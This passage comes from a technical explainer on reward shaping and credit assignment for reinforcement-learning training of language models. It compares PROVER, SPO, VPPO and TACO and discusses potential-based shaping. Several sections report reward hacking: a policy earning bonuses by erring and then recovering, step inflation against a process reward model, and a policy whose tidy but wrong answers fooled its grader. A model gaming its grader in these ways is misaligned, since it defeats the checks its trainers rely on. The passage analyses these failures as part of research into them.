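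In the example with four values, the segment from 0.5 to 0.9 would earn a bonus of 0.4, while the later fall to 0.7 would bring no penalty. The total therefore depends on which segment gets the bonus. But the policy doesn't choose the segment, and the judge looks for the shortest useful one, not the one with the largest bonus.

A policy might still benefit from getting into trouble and then recovering. If a careless turn lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2 and the next turn restores it, the recovery can earn 0.4. The judge is instructed to exclude the mistake but can select a valid correction. This is hard to exploit because the careless turn itself gets no bonus and the method always picks the shortest successful attempt, which will usually contain fewer detours.

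Dropping negative estimates also rewards luck, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. If a segment has no effect and the true chance of success is 0.5 on both sides of it, the estimate is positive about 40% of the time, and the expected bonus is about 0.1. For comparison, a successful attempt in a group with two successes has an advantage of 0.75.

PROVER raised the average success rate across a household simulator, a shopping site and a search task from 54.1% to 59.4% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 64.4% for a 4-billion-parameter one. With random segments, the larger model averaged 59.7%, slightly below plain GRPO, so the choice of segment seems to account for the gain. Using the judge's segments probably also limits the reward for luck, since 62.5% of them earned a bonus on the search task, compared with 19.5% of random ones.

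PROVER beat SPO in five of six comparisons, even though only SPO's total stays the same wherever the boundaries fall. This is weak evidence against invariance because Jung and colleagues, to save computing time, applied SPO only to successful attempts and cut them into thirds. The comparisons also don't show how much the results would differ between training runs, since the reported variation comes from repeated evaluations.

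### The same total on different tokens

Even when the total reward stays the same, moving the boundaries can greatly change how training treats individual tokens. Suppose the three steps with changes of +0.1, +0.3 and −0.2 have 10, 10 and 80 tokens, and each token receives its unit's score. With both cuts, training pushes down the last step's 80 tokens with a score of −0.2 each, and the scores of all 100 tokens add up to −12. With no cuts, training pushes every token up with a score of +0.2, and the scores add up to +20.

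For SPO, this difference mostly averages out over many samples. The value at a segment's start is a valid baseline for every token in the segment, because it doesn't depend on which token comes next. The value at the segment's end equals, on average, the value just after the token. So moving the cuts changes the noise in the update but not its average direction, as long as the values are accurate and the rule places each cut using only the text so far. This isn't guaranteed with PRM scores, because they can rise or fall predictably for reasons unrelated to the policy's real chance of success.

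In practice, results also depend on noise and on which tokens receive credit. Guo and colleagues apply a segment's advantage only to tokens to which the policy assigned fairly low probability. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, this version of SPO reached 56.7% on GSM8K, compared with 55.0% when every token received credit. The same restriction raised GRPO from 45.7% to 53.6%, so most of SPO's lead over ordinary GRPO may come from the restriction rather than from SPO's segments.

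In the step inflation that Liu, Yu and colleagues found, the boundaries shifted while the total reward stayed nearly constant. In a wrong answer, their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), puts a single reward of 0.5 on the last token before the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8. The total is 0.5 however finely the policy divides its work, as long as at least one correct step comes before the error. Finer steps only changed how many of the early tokens shared the credit.

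Crediting those early tokens made sense. Of 3,000 wrong answers, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct part averaged 34% of the steps. On eight of 30 competition problems, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but found the solution at least once when it restarted from the correct part of a failed attempt.

Using the PRM only to detect the first error also removes any benefit from raising a step's score from 0.85 to 0.95. With the correction for step inflation, VPPO beat GRPO by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points on each of three models. A reward that mixed correctness with the mean PRM score did worse than GRPO on all three. This result fits the problems with averaging, although Liu, Yu and colleagues don't show that the policy gamed the mean.

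### A grader that gives the wrong values

Telescoping doesn't make the potential accurate. If the final potential stays in the reward, a policy can earn more by getting the grader to score a wrong answer as correct. *VeriGate* gives an example from a policy trained on PRM scores. The answer was tidy, with clear steps, and earned a high process reward, but it contained a basic error and reached the wrong result. Like the small policy that fooled the Skywork PRM, this policy didn't need favorable boundaries.

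Setting the final potential to zero removes this gain from the total, but a bad potential can still mislead training. If the grader overrates a confident opening, the opening gets too much credit and the later text gets a corresponding penalty. Under the theorem, the best policy stays the same, but training may not reach it within a few hundred updates.

### Faster learning as the purpose

When the final potential is zero, shaping adds the same total to every answer to a prompt. If GRPO adds that total to the reward for the whole answer, subtracting the group average removes it. When the final potential isn't zero, the total still depends only on the potentials at the start and end of the answer, so it can't make training favor a clear derivation over a confused one if both start and end at the same values. Using a PRM may therefore seem pointless.

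The usual reply is that shaping is meant to speed up learning. *TACO* (2026) says that it changes how fast and where credit flows, not which policy is best. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved a precise version of this for some simpler algorithms: a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial action-value estimates include the potential, so a good potential helps in the same way as good initial estimates. The shaping rewards also make step penalties like those *ScalePRM* mentions unnecessary, as long as the software preserves the telescoping sum.

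*TACO* applies GRPO's normalisation to its process rewards and only approximates the value of each state, so it treats the theorem as support for the design, not as a guarantee for the whole system.

In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, SPO was more accurate than GRPO after the same amount of training time, which is some evidence that it learns faster. But sampling at every cut can be slow. In the household simulator, Jung and colleagues found that SPO took 6.7 minutes per update with the larger model, compared with 3.4 for GRPO, and their success rates were almost the same (94.3% and 93.8%). A telescoping reward is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when continuations are quick to sample or a reliable potential is already available.
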